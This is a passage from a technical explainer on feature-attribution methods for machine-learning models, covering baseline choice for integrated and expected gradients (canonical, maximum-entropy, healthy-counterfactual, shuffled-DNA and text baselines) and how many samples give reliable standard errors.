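The two methods would lead to nearly the same conclusions about which features matter overall, but they disagree almost half the time about the most important pixel in a single image. This disagreement is less serious than it sounds, because neighbouring pixels can have nearly equal attributions, and on average the methods share about four of their top five pixels. But even the 20% disagreement on house prices would matter to a lender or doctor who must give the main reason for one decision.

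An all-black baseline gives attributions that are much further from CIG's, with an aggregate correlation of about 0.75 on the digits. Using the mean image as the baseline gives attributions as close to CIG's as those from expected gradients. These comparisons don't show which method is more accurate, because neither dataset comes with correct attributions.

Another difficulty with the digits is that few real images can be close to neutral. A neutral image would get a probability of about 10% for every digit, whereas the network's average loss on the test images corresponds to a typical probability of about 94% for the correct digit. The weights are spread broadly, with an effective size of 341 out of 1,257 training images. The adjustment in step 3 makes the average output neutral, but it can do so by balancing a confident "3" against a confident "7". When a model has few near-neutral inputs,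 CIG moves closer to expected gradients with reweighted data.

### Whether CIG keeps the properties of integrated gradients

Hentschel states that CIG inherits the axiomatic properties of integrated gradients, and most of them do carry over. Features that the model ignores get zero attribution, and two models with identical outputs get identical attributions, since the weights depend only on the outputs. Completeness holds relative to $f_0$. Symmetry holds when the two features are exchangeable in the data, as with expected gradients.

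CIG does not satisfy linearity, because its baselines depend on the model. The running example is the sum of two models, $(x_1 - 1)^2$ and $x_2$. The first has a neutral prediction of 2, so every neutral baseline has $(x'_1 - 1)^2 = 2$, and the attributions at $(3, 1)$ are $(2, 0)$. The second has a neutral prediction of 0, and its attributions at the same point are $(0, 1)$. The two sets of attributions add up to $(2, 1)$, but CIG gives about $(2.44, 0.56)$ for the combined model. Expected gradients gives $(2, 1)$ whether it is applied to the combined model or to each model separately and summed.

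This matters for an ensemble, a model that averages the outputs of several others. A user can explain an ensemble with expected gradients by averaging its members' attributions, but with CIG that average may differ from the ensemble's own attributions. CIG also makes two versions of a model harder to compare, because retraining can change an attribution just by changing which cases count as neutral.

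The companion paper claims, more carefully, that Shapley values satisfy the axioms for the game that a given background defines. The same is true of CIG once the weights are fixed. Using the same weights for several models restores linearity, but the weighted mean output may then not be neutral for all of them.

### Three definitions of a neutral output

The class frequencies are only one way to define a prediction without information. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) proposes the output with maximum entropy, which gives every class the same probability. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) builds an attribution method on this idea.

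The two definitions agree when all classes are equally common but differ for rare classes. When expected gradients explains raw scores, it uses a third value, the mean raw score. Suppose a model predicts a 1% probability of disease for 90% of patients and a 99% probability for the other 10%. The mean probability is 10.8%, which is also the disease's frequency if the model is calibrated. The raw score is the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and its mean over the patients corresponds to a probability of only 2.5%. The table shows the total, in log-odds, that the attributions would have to explain for two new patients.

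| Neutral output | Probability | Patient with 20% risk | Patient with 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal class probabilities | 50% | −1.39 | −2.94 |
| Class frequencies | 10.8% | +0.73 | −0.83 |
| Mean log-odds | 2.5% | +2.29 | +0.73 |

The patient with a 20% risk is nearly twice as likely as average to have the disease, but an explanation that starts from equal probabilities would show why the risk is so low. The 5% patient is below the average risk, but expected gradients on log-odds would explain why the score is high. Hentschel's two papers also differ on this point. The CIG paper uses the class frequencies, while the companion paper uses the mean raw scores.

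Equal probabilities make sense if the question is why the model favours one class at all. They are misleading for a rare disease, where a doctor starts from the base rate. Martino and Tschiatschek also allow other target outputs, such as a tie between two classes or an output that favours a chosen alternative class.

### Moving the input until its prediction is neutral

FRInGe builds its baseline from the input instead of drawing baselines from data. It changes the input step by step, steering the prediction towards equal probabilities along the shortest path between the two probability distributions. For path length, it uses the Fisher-Rao distance, which measures how distinguishable two distributions are. It adds up the gradients along the way, and the final changed input is the baseline.

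That endpoint can miss its target of equal probabilities. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, the endpoint's average distance from equal probabilities was 2.4 when there was no limit on how far each step could change the image. The maximum distance, at complete certainty, is 6.9. Adding a limit usually makes the gradient sum more accurate but leaves the endpoint further from the target. Even with the limit, the attributions for ResNet-50 missed the actual change in output by 42% on average.

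Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six networks. FRInGe beat expected gradients on all six networks in insertion and deletion tests and in a variant that checks whether attribution sizes match the changes in confidence. But expected gradients used only eight baselines, and FRInGe's settings were tuned partly on the same photographs and tests.

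The benchmark is weak evidence for equal probabilities as a reference, because FRInGe also smooths the changes it makes to an image. With the same target but no smoothing, it fell below expected gradients on the size-sensitive insertion test for four of the six networks. The smoothing seems to account for much of its advantage. ImageNet's classes are also nearly equal in frequency, so the experiment cannot show which definition of neutrality is better. FRInGe took 44 to 319 seconds per image, compared with 2 to 15 seconds for integrated gradients with 300 steps.

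Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject starting from a chosen output. They consider it almost impossible to find an input that makes a deep network produce that output, and FRInGe's missed endpoints support this claim. CIG avoids the search by choosing among existing cases, though it depends on enough of them being near neutral. Cui and Fan instead recommend an all-zero input, with whatever output results, because they regard zero, where pixel values start, as the natural reference. But this choice brings back the blind spot for dark pixels, and the model may make a confident prediction for the black image.

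### Healthy versions of a patient's scan

In medical images, a low value can be a sign of disease. For example, manometry, which records pressure in the gullet, shows some disorders as missing pressure waves. An all-zero baseline gives no attribution to values of zero, so the explanation can miss the regions that show the disease.

Geiger and colleagues address this in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* by requiring "semantic missingness", which means the baseline must contain no evidence for the disease, look like a realistic scan and stay close to the patient's own scan. They use generative models to produce a healthy counterfactual version of the patient's scan as the baseline.

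They tested the idea on manometry recordings, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans in which masks marked the diseased region. The table shows the share of attribution that fell outside the marked region, so lower is better. The generated scans in the table come from a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it while guiding the result towards a healthy scan.

| Baselines | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
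|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 50 random training scans | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy training scans | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One healthy version of the patient's scan | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 50 healthy versions of the patient's scan | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Restricting the baselines in expected gradients to healthy people barely changes the result. These baselines fit the question "Why diseased rather than healthy?", but other people's anatomy differs from the patient's everywhere, and all those differences can receive attribution. Most of the improvement comes from using a baseline that keeps the patient's own anatomy. Averaging over 50 such baselines is almost no better than using one.

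The test favours this approach, however. Geiger and colleagues prove that a perfect counterfactual puts all attribution on the features that differ, because a single baseline gives none to features that match it. This is useful, but it becomes harmful if the model relies on a matching feature. Suppose a network recognises a collapsed lung by the drainage tube of patients who have already been treated. If the counterfactual shows a healthy lung but leaves the tube in place, the tube would get no attribution, and the map would look medically sensible while hiding the model's reliance on the tube.

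In one of their experiments, they ranked pixels using a map with attributions only inside the marked region, then removed the highest-ranked pixels first. If the networks relied on that region alone, their confidence should have fallen quickly, but it did not on any of the three datasets. Either the networks also use information elsewhere, or the altered images are too unnatural for the test to work. The experiment cannot show which. The scores in the table therefore measure agreement with the medical annotations, not necessarily with what the model uses.

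A healthy version of the scan is not neutral in Hentschel's sense either. The neutral prediction is the frequency of the disease, but a good classifier gives a healthy scan a probability of disease near zero. The healthy and neutral baselines therefore suit different questions.

### One class against another

A similar contrast arises when a user asks why a classifier chose one class rather than a particular other one, such as one bird species rather than a similar one. Baselines from the second class help, but the output to explain matters as well. Suppose the scores for classes A and B are

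$$f_A = x_1 + x_2, \qquad f_B = x_1 + x_3 .$$

The input $(1, 1, 0)$ belongs to class A and the baseline $(1, 0, 1)$ belongs to class B. With this baseline, explaining $f_A$ gives $(0, 1, 0)$. Explaining the difference $f_A - f_B$ gives $(0, 1, 1)$, which also credits the absence of the third feature, which marks class B. With an all-zero baseline, explaining $f_A$ gives $(1, 1, 0)$, so half of the credit goes to the first feature, which both classes share.

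GANMEX, a 2021 method by Shih, Tien and Karnin, generates a baseline for such comparisons. It trains an image generator together with the classifier being explained, to produce the closest realistic image of the other class. *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) instead changes the input step by step until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of an example from the other class.

A baseline that is close to another class inside the network may not be useful. In Geiger and colleagues' medical tests, IG2 put 88%, 96% and 91% of its attribution outside the marked regions, worse than an all-zero baseline on all three datasets. In Martino and Tschiatschek's tests, IG2 produced the most concentrated maps but had lower insertion scores than expected gradients on all six networks.

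### Two forecasts from the same bank

Sometimes the question is about a single reference case, and averaging over others would answer a different question. Banks regularly repeat forecasts of their credit losses for stress tests and accounting, and have to explain why the result changed from one run to the next. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, compare several attribution methods for this task by their formulas and the computation they require, but don't test them on actual forecasts.

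Suppose a bank's model forecast a loss of $100 million last year and forecasts $130 million this year. Integrated gradients with last year's inputs as the baseline explains the $30 million increase. If expected gradients instead uses a range of plausible earlier runs as baselines, and their mean forecast is $115 million, its attributions sum to $15 million. It explains the increase since last year only if every baseline is last year's run. A wider set is useful if the bank wants to compare this year's forecast with a typical one.

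Neither gradient method works for every input of such a system. A portfolio may contain different loans each year, and there is no meaningful halfway point between two versions of the model's code. Banks also sort continuous values into bands. If a forecast rises by 5 million when a loan exceeds 80% of the property's value, a change from 78% to 82% causes the full increase. But the slope is zero on both sides of the threshold, so a gradient method attributes none of the increase to the change. For such inputs, Mei and Lin recommend switching the whole input from old to new and computing Shapley values.

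### Shuffled DNA sequences

Shrikumar and colleagues' shuffled sequences are suitable baselines for asking why one arrangement of letters scores higher than other arrangements of the same letters. They cannot be used to explain an effect of the letters' proportions, because shuffling leaves those proportions unchanged.

For example, let the model's output be the share of Gs and Cs in a sequence of ten letters, and let the input have six of them. Every shuffle of the input also scores 0.6, so the attributions sum to zero. But averaged over all shuffles, each G or C gets 0.04 and each A or T gets −0.06. A plot of these values would suggest that particular positions matter, although the model's output doesn't depend on order. If the baselines are instead other DNA sequences in which 40% of the letters are G or C, the values become 0.06 and −0.04. They sum to 0.2, the amount by which the input's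 share of Gs and Cs exceeds that of the baselines.

A stricter shuffle keeps the number of each pair of neighbouring letters, such as C followed by G. This removes the effect of pair frequency from the total, which helps a user looking for longer patterns. It would be a mistake if the user wanted to study pair frequency itself.

Networks usually receive each letter as four numbers, 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. If the input has an A where the baseline has a G, going from baseline to input changes the number for A from 0 to 1 and the number for G from 1 to 0, and both changes can receive attribution. The position's attribution is the sum of the attributions to all four numbers. A plot that shows only the attribution to the letter present can leave out part of the effect, and its values may not satisfy completeness.

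### Text of different lengths

Text is harder to compare because passages rarely have the same length, and the word at position 12 in one has no natural counterpart in another. Expected gradients subtracts the baseline from the input position by position, normally using the words' embeddings, so the user has to cut longer baselines and pad shorter ones with a special entry that stands for no text.

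This can make a word's attribution depend on where it appears. Suppose a model adds up a score for each word, where padding scores 0 and words in the baseline texts score 0.2 on average. A word that scores 0.5 gets an attribution of 0.3 near the beginning, where every baseline has a word. If only one baseline in ten reaches position 60, the average baseline score there is 0.02, and the same word gets 0.48. The word's own score is the same at both positions, so the difference comes entirely from the lengths of the baseline texts.

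Using baselines of the same length as the input avoids this effect, though it still compares unrelated words. A baseline made entirely of padding compares the text with no text, but it is again a single baseline with its own blind spots. To answer "Why negative rather than positive?", a user can change a few words of the passage and use the result as the baseline. As with the healthy version of a scan, whatever stays unchanged receives no attribution.

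Language models also split text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and add special markers at the start and end. These markers should be in the same positions in the input and the baseline. Otherwise the method may compare a word with an end marker, and part of the word's attribution will reflect how the model detects the end of the text.

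## How many samples are enough

An estimate of expected gradients changes from run to run because each run draws different baselines and path positions. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws. The number needed depends on the model, the input and the feature, because these affect how much individual draws vary.

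### Variance between baselines and along the path

One draw for feature $i$ can miss the true attribution for two reasons. The integrated gradients attribution for the drawn baseline may differ from the average over all baselines, and the slope at the drawn path position may differ from the average slope on that path. Let $V_b$ be the variance of $\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')$ between baselines, and let $V_a$ be the variance along the path, averaged over baselines. A single draw has variance $V_b + V_a$. With $m$ baselines and $n$ independent random positions on each path, the variance of the estimate is

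$$\frac{V_b + V_a/n}{m} ,$$

and the standard error is its square root. Extra positions on each path reduce only the second term, while extra baselines reduce both.

For the running example, $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$ with standard normal baselines, Hentschel gives between-baseline variances of 6 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The variance along the path also has an exact value. At $x_1 = 3$, one draw for the first feature is

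$$2(3 - x'_1)\big(x'_1 - 1 + \alpha(3 - x'_1)\big) .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, this rises in a straight line by $2(3 - x'_1)^2$. For a baseline value of −1, it rises from −16 to 16 and averages 0 over the path. A uniform variable on an interval of width $w$ has variance $w^2/12$, so the variance along one path is $(3 - x'_1)^4/3$. Averaged over the baselines, this variance is 46.

The total variance of one draw is therefore $6 + 46 = 52$, for a true attribution of 2. The standard error is $\sqrt{52/5}$, or about 3.2, with 5 draws (the default in Captum) and about 0.51 with 200 draws (the default in SHAP). At the input $(3, 1)$, the first feature should rank above the second, which has an attribution of 1. This order is wrong in about 3% of runs with 200 draws and roughly a third of runs with 5.

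The second feature's slope is 1 everywhere, so sampling along the path adds no variance, and 200 draws give a standard error of 0.07. The first feature needs 52 times as many draws to reach the same precision.

The number of draws needed also depends on the input. The first feature's path variance is $(x_1^4 + 6x_1^2 + 3)/3$, which is 46 at $x_1 = 3$ but only 1 at $x_1 = 0$. An input with $x_1 = 3$ therefore needs about seven times as many draws as one with $x_1 = 0$. People often want explanations for unusual inputs, and a number of draws tested on typical inputs may be far too small for them.

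### Dividing a fixed number of gradient calls

With $G$ gradient calls in total, $m = G/n$, and the variance becomes $(nV_b + V_a)/G$. This is smallest at $n = 1$, where each gradient call uses a new baseline. The table shows the first feature's standard error for several ways of allocating 200 calls.

| Baselines | Random positions per baseline | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.51 |
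| 100 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 50 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 200 | 2.50 |

Using two positions per baseline loses little precision here, because most of the variance comes from the path. It also lets a user estimate the two variances separately. The two results for each baseline share that baseline but not their path positions, so their covariance across baselines estimates $V_b$. With one position per baseline, a user sees only the total variance of 52 and can't tell how much of it is real disagreement between baselines.

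The rule $n = 1$ assumes random positions. Evenly spaced positions can do better on smooth models. For such models, *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) gives an error of order $1/m$ for a deterministic sum over $m$ points, compared with $1/\sqrt{m}$ for random sampling.

The rule also holds only if producing a baseline takes no compute. This is nearly true when baselines are rows of a dataset, but not when they are healthy versions of a scan that a diffusion model has to generate. If producing a baseline takes as much compute as $c$ gradient calls, the best number of positions per baseline is about $\sqrt{cV_a/V_b}$. With the variances in this example and $c = 100$, that is 28.

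The choice of baseline distribution changes both the variance between baselines and the variance from sampling positions along the path. Hentschel adds up the two features' between-baseline variances and gets 7 for expected gradients and 1.83 for Canonical Integrated Gradients, whose baselines all have a near-neutral prediction. If the integral for each baseline were exact, expected gradients would need 3.8 times as many baselines for the same precision. With one random position per baseline, at the input $(3, 1)$, sampling the path adds 46 to the first total and roughly 34 to the second, which reduces the ratio to about 1.5.

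### Errors that the completeness check misses

Completeness is the usual test of whether integrated gradients has used enough points. For expected gradients, the result of this test depends on which output the user compares the sum of the attributions with. One option is the mean output over the baselines drawn in that run. Captum's optional completeness gap is of this kind, because it compares each draw with its own baseline. This gap contains only path error, so it is zero if every path integral is exact, however few baselines there are.

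In the running example, a run with 200 baselines and one position each typically has a gap of about 0.48, and the first feature's standard error is 0.51. A run with 20 baselines and exact integrals has no gap, but the first feature's standard error is 0.55. A user who chose between the two runs by their gaps would pick the less precise one.

On a linear model, attributions from a single draw pass the completeness check even when they are far from the true values. In the earlier credit example, the score is income in thousands minus 10 points per missed payment, and the applicant has an income of 40 and two missed payments. Suppose the baseline drawn is an applicant with an income of 60 and one missed payment. The attributions are −20 for income and −10 for missed payments, which sum to −30, the difference between the applicant's score of 20 and the baseline's score of 50. The true attributions,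 taken against all applicants, are −5 and −5.

A better test uses the mean output over the whole baseline distribution, or over a large sample from it. Computing this mean takes only forward passes, and the user can reuse it for every input. In the credit example, the mean score is 30, so the attributions should sum to −10, but they sum to −30. Hentschel shows that when the path integrals are exact, the remaining gap is the difference between the mean output of the drawn baselines and that of the full reference distribution.

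Even this test can miss errors that cancel. If every baseline has exactly the neutral prediction, which is the aim of Canonical Integrated Gradients, each one gives the right total. But in the running example, the attributions from a single neutral baseline are still typically off by about 0.96 for each feature, in opposite directions. Path errors can cancel too. For $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, a draw at path position 0.25 gives $(0.5, -0.5)$ and the exact integral gives $(1, -1)$, but both sum to 0.

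A large gap is therefore good evidence of a problem, but individual attributions can be inaccurate even when the gap is small. To check them, the user needs a standard error for each feature.

### Sample counts in published work

Erion and colleagues tested convergence on a synthetic dataset with 60 features, in which some groups of three features have a correlation of 0.99. They explained all 1,000 examples with different numbers of background samples and measured the mean absolute difference from a run that used 1,000 background samples. They considered the attributions well converged at 100 to 200 samples and used 200 for their benchmarks.

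This is a favourable case for expected gradients. The target was a linear function of the features, and a network that learns such a function has nearly constant gradients along the path. The mean difference is also taken over every feature of every example, so it can hide large errors in a few of them.

The shape of a convergence curve doesn't help much either. The error falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ independent draws, so the curve eventually looks flat on any problem. Going from 10 draws to 100 removes 68% of the error at 10 draws, and going from 100 to 200 removes only another 9%. But the size of the remaining error depends on the variance of a single draw. In the running example, the curve has the same shape, and the error at 200 draws is still a quarter of the first feature's attribution.

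In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues ran each method on photographs with 500 samples. With the same number of samples, expected gradients converged more slowly than integrated gradients, which has only one path to integrate over. They judged convergence by how closely the attributions summed to the required total, so their result doesn't show that 500 samples are enough for each pixel's attribution to converge. They also ask how to compare baselines fairly when some need more samples than others, and suggest that future work vary the number of samples. They consider it subjective whether avoiding the blind spot of a single-colour baseline justifies the slower convergence.

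### The size of the background set

The draws usually come from a background set that is itself a sample. If the set has $B$ rows drawn at random from a larger population, its own mean attribution differs from the population's. With $k$ draws from the set and one position per draw, the variance around the population value is approximately

$$\frac{V_b}{B} + \frac{V_b + V_a}{k} .$$

More draws don't reduce the first term. With 100 background rows, the standard error for the first feature in the running example is about 0.57 after 200 draws, and more draws can't bring it below 0.24. You can't detect this remaining error by repeating runs on the same 100 rows, because every run shares it. The first term is zero only if the background set is the whole population of interest, such as every application a bank accepted last year.

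In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of error for SHAP's DeepExplainer, which averages DeepLIFT-style scores over all the background rows. They trained a small network to predict deaths in a dataset of 44,918 intensive care admissions. For each of several background sizes between 100 and 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random backgrounds and used each one to explain the network's predictions for the same 13,476 patients.

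In theory, going from 100 rows to 1,000 cuts the variance by a factor of 10. Summed over the 21 reported variables, the variance of the attributions' absolute values fell by a factor of nearly 13. The factor for single variables ranged from about 5 for heart rate to 23 for sodium, so the theory describes the overall trend much better than it describes any one variable.

They also ranked the variables by total absolute attribution over all patients and used two scores to compare the rankings from different backgrounds. One score measures whether the same variables fall in the same quarter of the ranking, and the other measures whether neighbouring variables stay in the same order. Both equal 1 for identical rankings.

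| Background rows | Same quarter | Same order of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.432 |
| 500 | 0.904 | 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 0.924 | 0.644 |

The order score takes a fourth root, so the share of neighbouring pairs that stay in order is lower than the score. The order is least stable in the middle of the ranking. With 1,000 rows, the score was 0.657 for the top quarter, 0.476 for the second and 0.818 for the bottom.

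Rankings can be unstable even over 13,476 patients, because errors for individual patients don't average out when every patient shares the same background. If that background happens to contain too many old patients, for example, it shifts every patient's age attribution.

The study covers one dataset and one network, and DeepExplainer divides the output among features differently from expected gradients. Research on the stability of other SHAP methods often concerns a different source of error. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023), for instance, varied the number of coalitions that Kernel SHAP samples to estimate Shapley values.

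Yuan and colleagues recommend using the largest background set that compute allows, possibly the whole training set. DeepExplainer's computation grows in proportion to the number of background rows, so a large set takes a lot of compute. With expected gradients, the number of gradient calls depends on the number of draws, not on the size of the set they come from. If the training set fits in memory, cutting it down to 100 rows saves no gradient calls and adds an avoidable error.

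### Setting the number of draws with a pilot run

Hentschel gives a rule for choosing the sample size from a small pilot run. He developed it for Canonical Integrated Gradients, but it works for any average of independent draws:

1. Choose a tolerance $t_j$ for each feature $j$, meaning the largest error that would not matter for the conclusion.
2. Run a pilot of, say, 50 draws. Keep the result of each draw and compute the variance $s_j^2$ of each feature's results.
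3. Compute $c^2 s_j^2 / t_j^2$ for each feature, where $c$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The largest of these numbers, rounded up, is the required number of draws.
4. Run that many draws and check the standard errors again.

For the first feature in the running example, a tolerance of 0.5 requires $1.96^2 \times 52 / 0.5^2$, or 800 draws. The second feature needs only 16. Tightening the tolerance to 0.2 raises the requirement for the first feature to 4,995. For 95% confidence that 60 features are all within their tolerances, a standard correction raises $c$ to about 3.34, which nearly triples the number of draws.

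The pilot's estimate of the variance can be wrong. For the first feature, the results of single draws have heavy tails, and the estimate from a pilot of 50 is typically off by about a third. The rule might then give 550 or 1,050 draws instead of 800. Hentschel therefore describes it as a diagnostic, not an exact guarantee. Charles Stein's 1945 two-stage procedure does guarantee the confidence level, but it assumes normally distributed data, and these results are not normally distributed.

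A pilot fails badly when the output changes sharply over a small part of the path. Suppose the output depends on one feature and rises by 1 over 1% of every path. A draw gives 100 with a probability of 1% and 0 otherwise, so a pilot of 50 draws has a 60% chance of seeing only zeros. In that case, the estimated attribution and its estimated standard error would both be 0, and the rule would require no more draws. The completeness check catches this failure because the attributions sum to 0 although the output has changed by 1. Saturated networks are prone to this problem. In Sturmfels and colleagues' example of integrated gradients on a photograph, the largest gradients occurred at small values of $\alpha$, and the output barely changed near the input.

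### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance set as a percentage of the output difference requires a very large number of draws when the prediction is close to the mean output, because the tolerance is then close to zero. Hentschel avoids this by adding a fixed amount to the percentage. At the input $(3, 1)$, the output is 3 above the mean, so a tolerance of 0.05 plus 10% of the difference is 0.35. His rule for the combined error of all features divides the total variance of 53 by $0.35^2$, which gives 433 draws. The combined error here is the square root of the expected sum of squared errors.

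To conclude that one feature matters more than another, the user needs the standard error of the difference between their attributions. Each draw uses the same baseline and path position for all features, so their errors are not independent, and combining their separate standard errors as if they were can give an answer that is too high or too low. The user should instead subtract the two results within each draw, then compute the variance of the differences. For a group of features, such as the numbers in a word's embedding or the pixels in a region, the user should likewise add up the group's results within each draw before computing the variance.

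### Getting standard errors from the software

The documentation for the `return_variances` option in SHAP's GradientExplainer doesn't specify whether it returns the variance of single draws or of their average. The variance of the average scales as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of background samples. An older SHAP file incorrectly describes the variance as scaling "by roughly 1/sqrt(N)", which is how the standard error scales.

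A user can find out what the installed version returns by raising `nsamples` from 200 to 800. If it returns the variance of single draws, the values should stay about the same. If it returns the variance of the average, they should fall to a quarter. If they fall by half, the software has divided the variance of single draws by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of draws, and the user would need to divide by $\sqrt{N}$ again to get the variance of the average.

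Repeated runs avoid the question and work with any package. Twenty runs of 10 draws use as many gradient calls as one run of 200, and their average is an equally good estimate. The standard deviation of the 20 results, divided by $\sqrt{20}$, is the standard error of that average. For the first feature in the running example, the runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.3, which gives a standard error of 0.51, the same as before. Each run needs a different random seed, which SHAP sets with `rseed`. To include the error from a small background set, each run also needs a newly drawn background.

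### Averages over many inputs

A few draws per input can be enough if the user only wants the average signed attribution over many inputs. The estimates are unbiased, so their average estimates the right quantity, and the sampling errors tend to cancel if each input has its own baselines. Hentschel recommends using the same baselines for every input when the user wants to compare individual cases closely, because every case then has the same approximation to the reference distribution. However, the errors then no longer average out across inputs, as in the intensive care rankings.

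Noise inflates average absolute attributions, which people commonly use to rank features, because taking the absolute value turns negative errors into positive ones. With 5 draws, the first feature's estimates at $x_1 = 3$ have an average magnitude of about 3, although the true attribution is 2. Averaging over more inputs doesn't remove this bias. The bias is larger for a feature with a highly variable slope than for one with a constant slope, and a feature that the model ignores stays at exactly zero. Hentschel therefore advises estimating each case precisely enough before taking absolute values.

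## Lowering the error for a fixed number of gradient calls

Choosing path positions and baselines more carefully can reduce the standard error without extra gradient calls. In the running example, $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$ at the input $(3, 1)$, path positions account for 46 of the first feature's single-draw variance of 52, so improving how they are chosen can reduce the error more than improving the choice of baselines.

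### Path positions

The table shows the first feature's standard error for four ways of spending 200 gradient calls. Its true attribution is 2.

| Path positions | Baselines | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 | 0.51 |
| Spread evenly over the draws | 200 | 0.31 |
| Mirrored pairs, $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$ | 100 | 0.24 |
| Midpoint, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 200 | 0.17 |

Spreading 200 positions evenly means dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into 200 equal parts, drawing one position at random from each part, and pairing the positions with the baselines in random order. This reduces the error because the first feature's average contribution rises along the path, from −8 at the baseline to 12 at the input, so a run that happens to draw too many positions near the input overestimates the attribution. Even spreading prevents that and removes about 33 of the 46 units of path variance. The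 other 13 remain because the contribution rises more steeply for some baselines than for others, and each baseline still gets only one position.

Spreading the positions evenly keeps the estimate unbiased and never does worse than random positions, provided the positions are paired with background rows at random. If the rows are sorted by age and the positions rise in the same order, the oldest patients always get positions near the input, which biases the result. The usual standard error formula doesn't work for evenly spread draws, because it treats them as independent and would still give 0.51. Repeated runs give the correct standard error, and 20 runs of 10 evenly spread draws are almost as precise as one run of 200.

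A mirrored pair uses two gradients for the same baseline, at $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$. In the earlier worked example with the baseline $(-1, 0.5)$, the first feature's contributions of −8 and 8 were such a pair, and their average, 0, is the exact attribution for this baseline. The midpoint, $\alpha = 0.5$, also gives 0 but needs only one call, so the same number of calls can cover twice as many baselines.

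Both methods remove all the path error here, but only because this model's gradient changes linearly along the path. Suppose instead that the output depends on one feature, rises by 1 over the first tenth of every path, and then stays flat. The gradient at the midpoint is always zero, so the midpoint method gives an attribution of 0 instead of 1, however many baselines it uses. If the rise is in the middle tenth, it gives 10. Mirrored pairs remain unbiased in both cases, but they can increase the error. With the rise in the middle tenth, the two positions in a pair always give the same result, so the standard error with 200 calls is 0.30, compared with 0.21 for random positions.

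The gradients of real networks do change sharply along the path. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured how fast the gradients of InceptionV3, an image classifier, change between a black image and a photograph. They change fastest near $\alpha = 0.1$, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. Swain and Singhi estimated these rates of change from 200 photographs and used them to choose points that suit the network better than evenly spaced ones. The table shows the average completeness error of integrated gradients, relative to the change in output, on about 40,000 photographs.

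| Points per path | Evenly spaced | Chosen for the network |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 |

Sixteen chosen points do nearly as well as 32 evenly spaced ones, but the advantage disappears by 128 points. The fourfold saving highlighted in the paper is for a different method, which starts from a blurred image. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also reports that adapting the points makes only a minor difference to ordinary integrated gradients. Taking each gradient at the midpoint of its interval may be a simpler way to get part of the gain. Swain and Singhi minimise an error that arises from taking it at the start, and for smooth gradients, using the midpoint cancels the leading term of that error.

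Their points don't carry over directly to expected gradients, because a photograph that emerges from black crosses a brightness threshold, but one that emerges from another photograph may not. A user who knows where the gradients are large can draw more positions there, provided they divide each result by the density of its position. In the example with the rise in the first tenth, putting half of the draws there lowers the standard error from 0.21 to 0.07. If the rise is in the middle tenth instead, the same choice raises the error to 0.29.

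Before relying on the midpoint, a user can check the completeness gap for each baseline. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for a sum over fixed points, this gap equals the error in integrating the total slope along the path. Errors in different features can cancel, so a small gap does not rule them out. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining graph-based Earth-system models, defaults to four steps per path for speed, although completeness still varies significantly at that setting.

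### Picking baselines by kernel thinning

Once the path error is small, most of the remaining error comes from the choice of baselines. Random samples are often unbalanced. If half of the patients in a dataset are women, a random set of 20 contains exactly 10 women only 18% of the time. A user could balance the sample by sex, but balancing it by hand on dozens of features and their combinations is impractical.

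Kernel thinning does this automatically. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two rows of data are. It can be used to compute a distance between two datasets, called the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's average on one dataset and its average on the other, over a broad class of smooth functions. Kernel thinning searches for a small subset with a small discrepancy from the full data by repeatedly splitting the data into two balanced halves and keeping one.

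Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, propose "compress then explain", which means running kernel thinning before computing explanations. They tested it on several explanation methods, including expected gradients, for which they used neural networks trained on 18 datasets. They selected about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ validation rows by thinning, random sampling or clustering, then measured how far the resulting attributions were from those computed with the full validation set, or with a large part of it for the biggest datasets. They repeated the sampling 33 times.

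| Dataset | Reduction in error against random sampling | Equivalent increase in random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35% | 2.4 times |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 40% | 2.8 times |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 21% | 1.6 times |

The last column follows from the square-root rule. It broadly agrees with Baniecki and colleagues' estimate that random sampling needs two to three times as many baselines to match thinning, though the CIFAR-10 figure is lower. Thinning 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second on a laptop-class processor, and the user can reuse the result for every input. Subsets chosen by clustering, which people sometimes use to pick representative rows, did not consistently match the full data better than random samples did.

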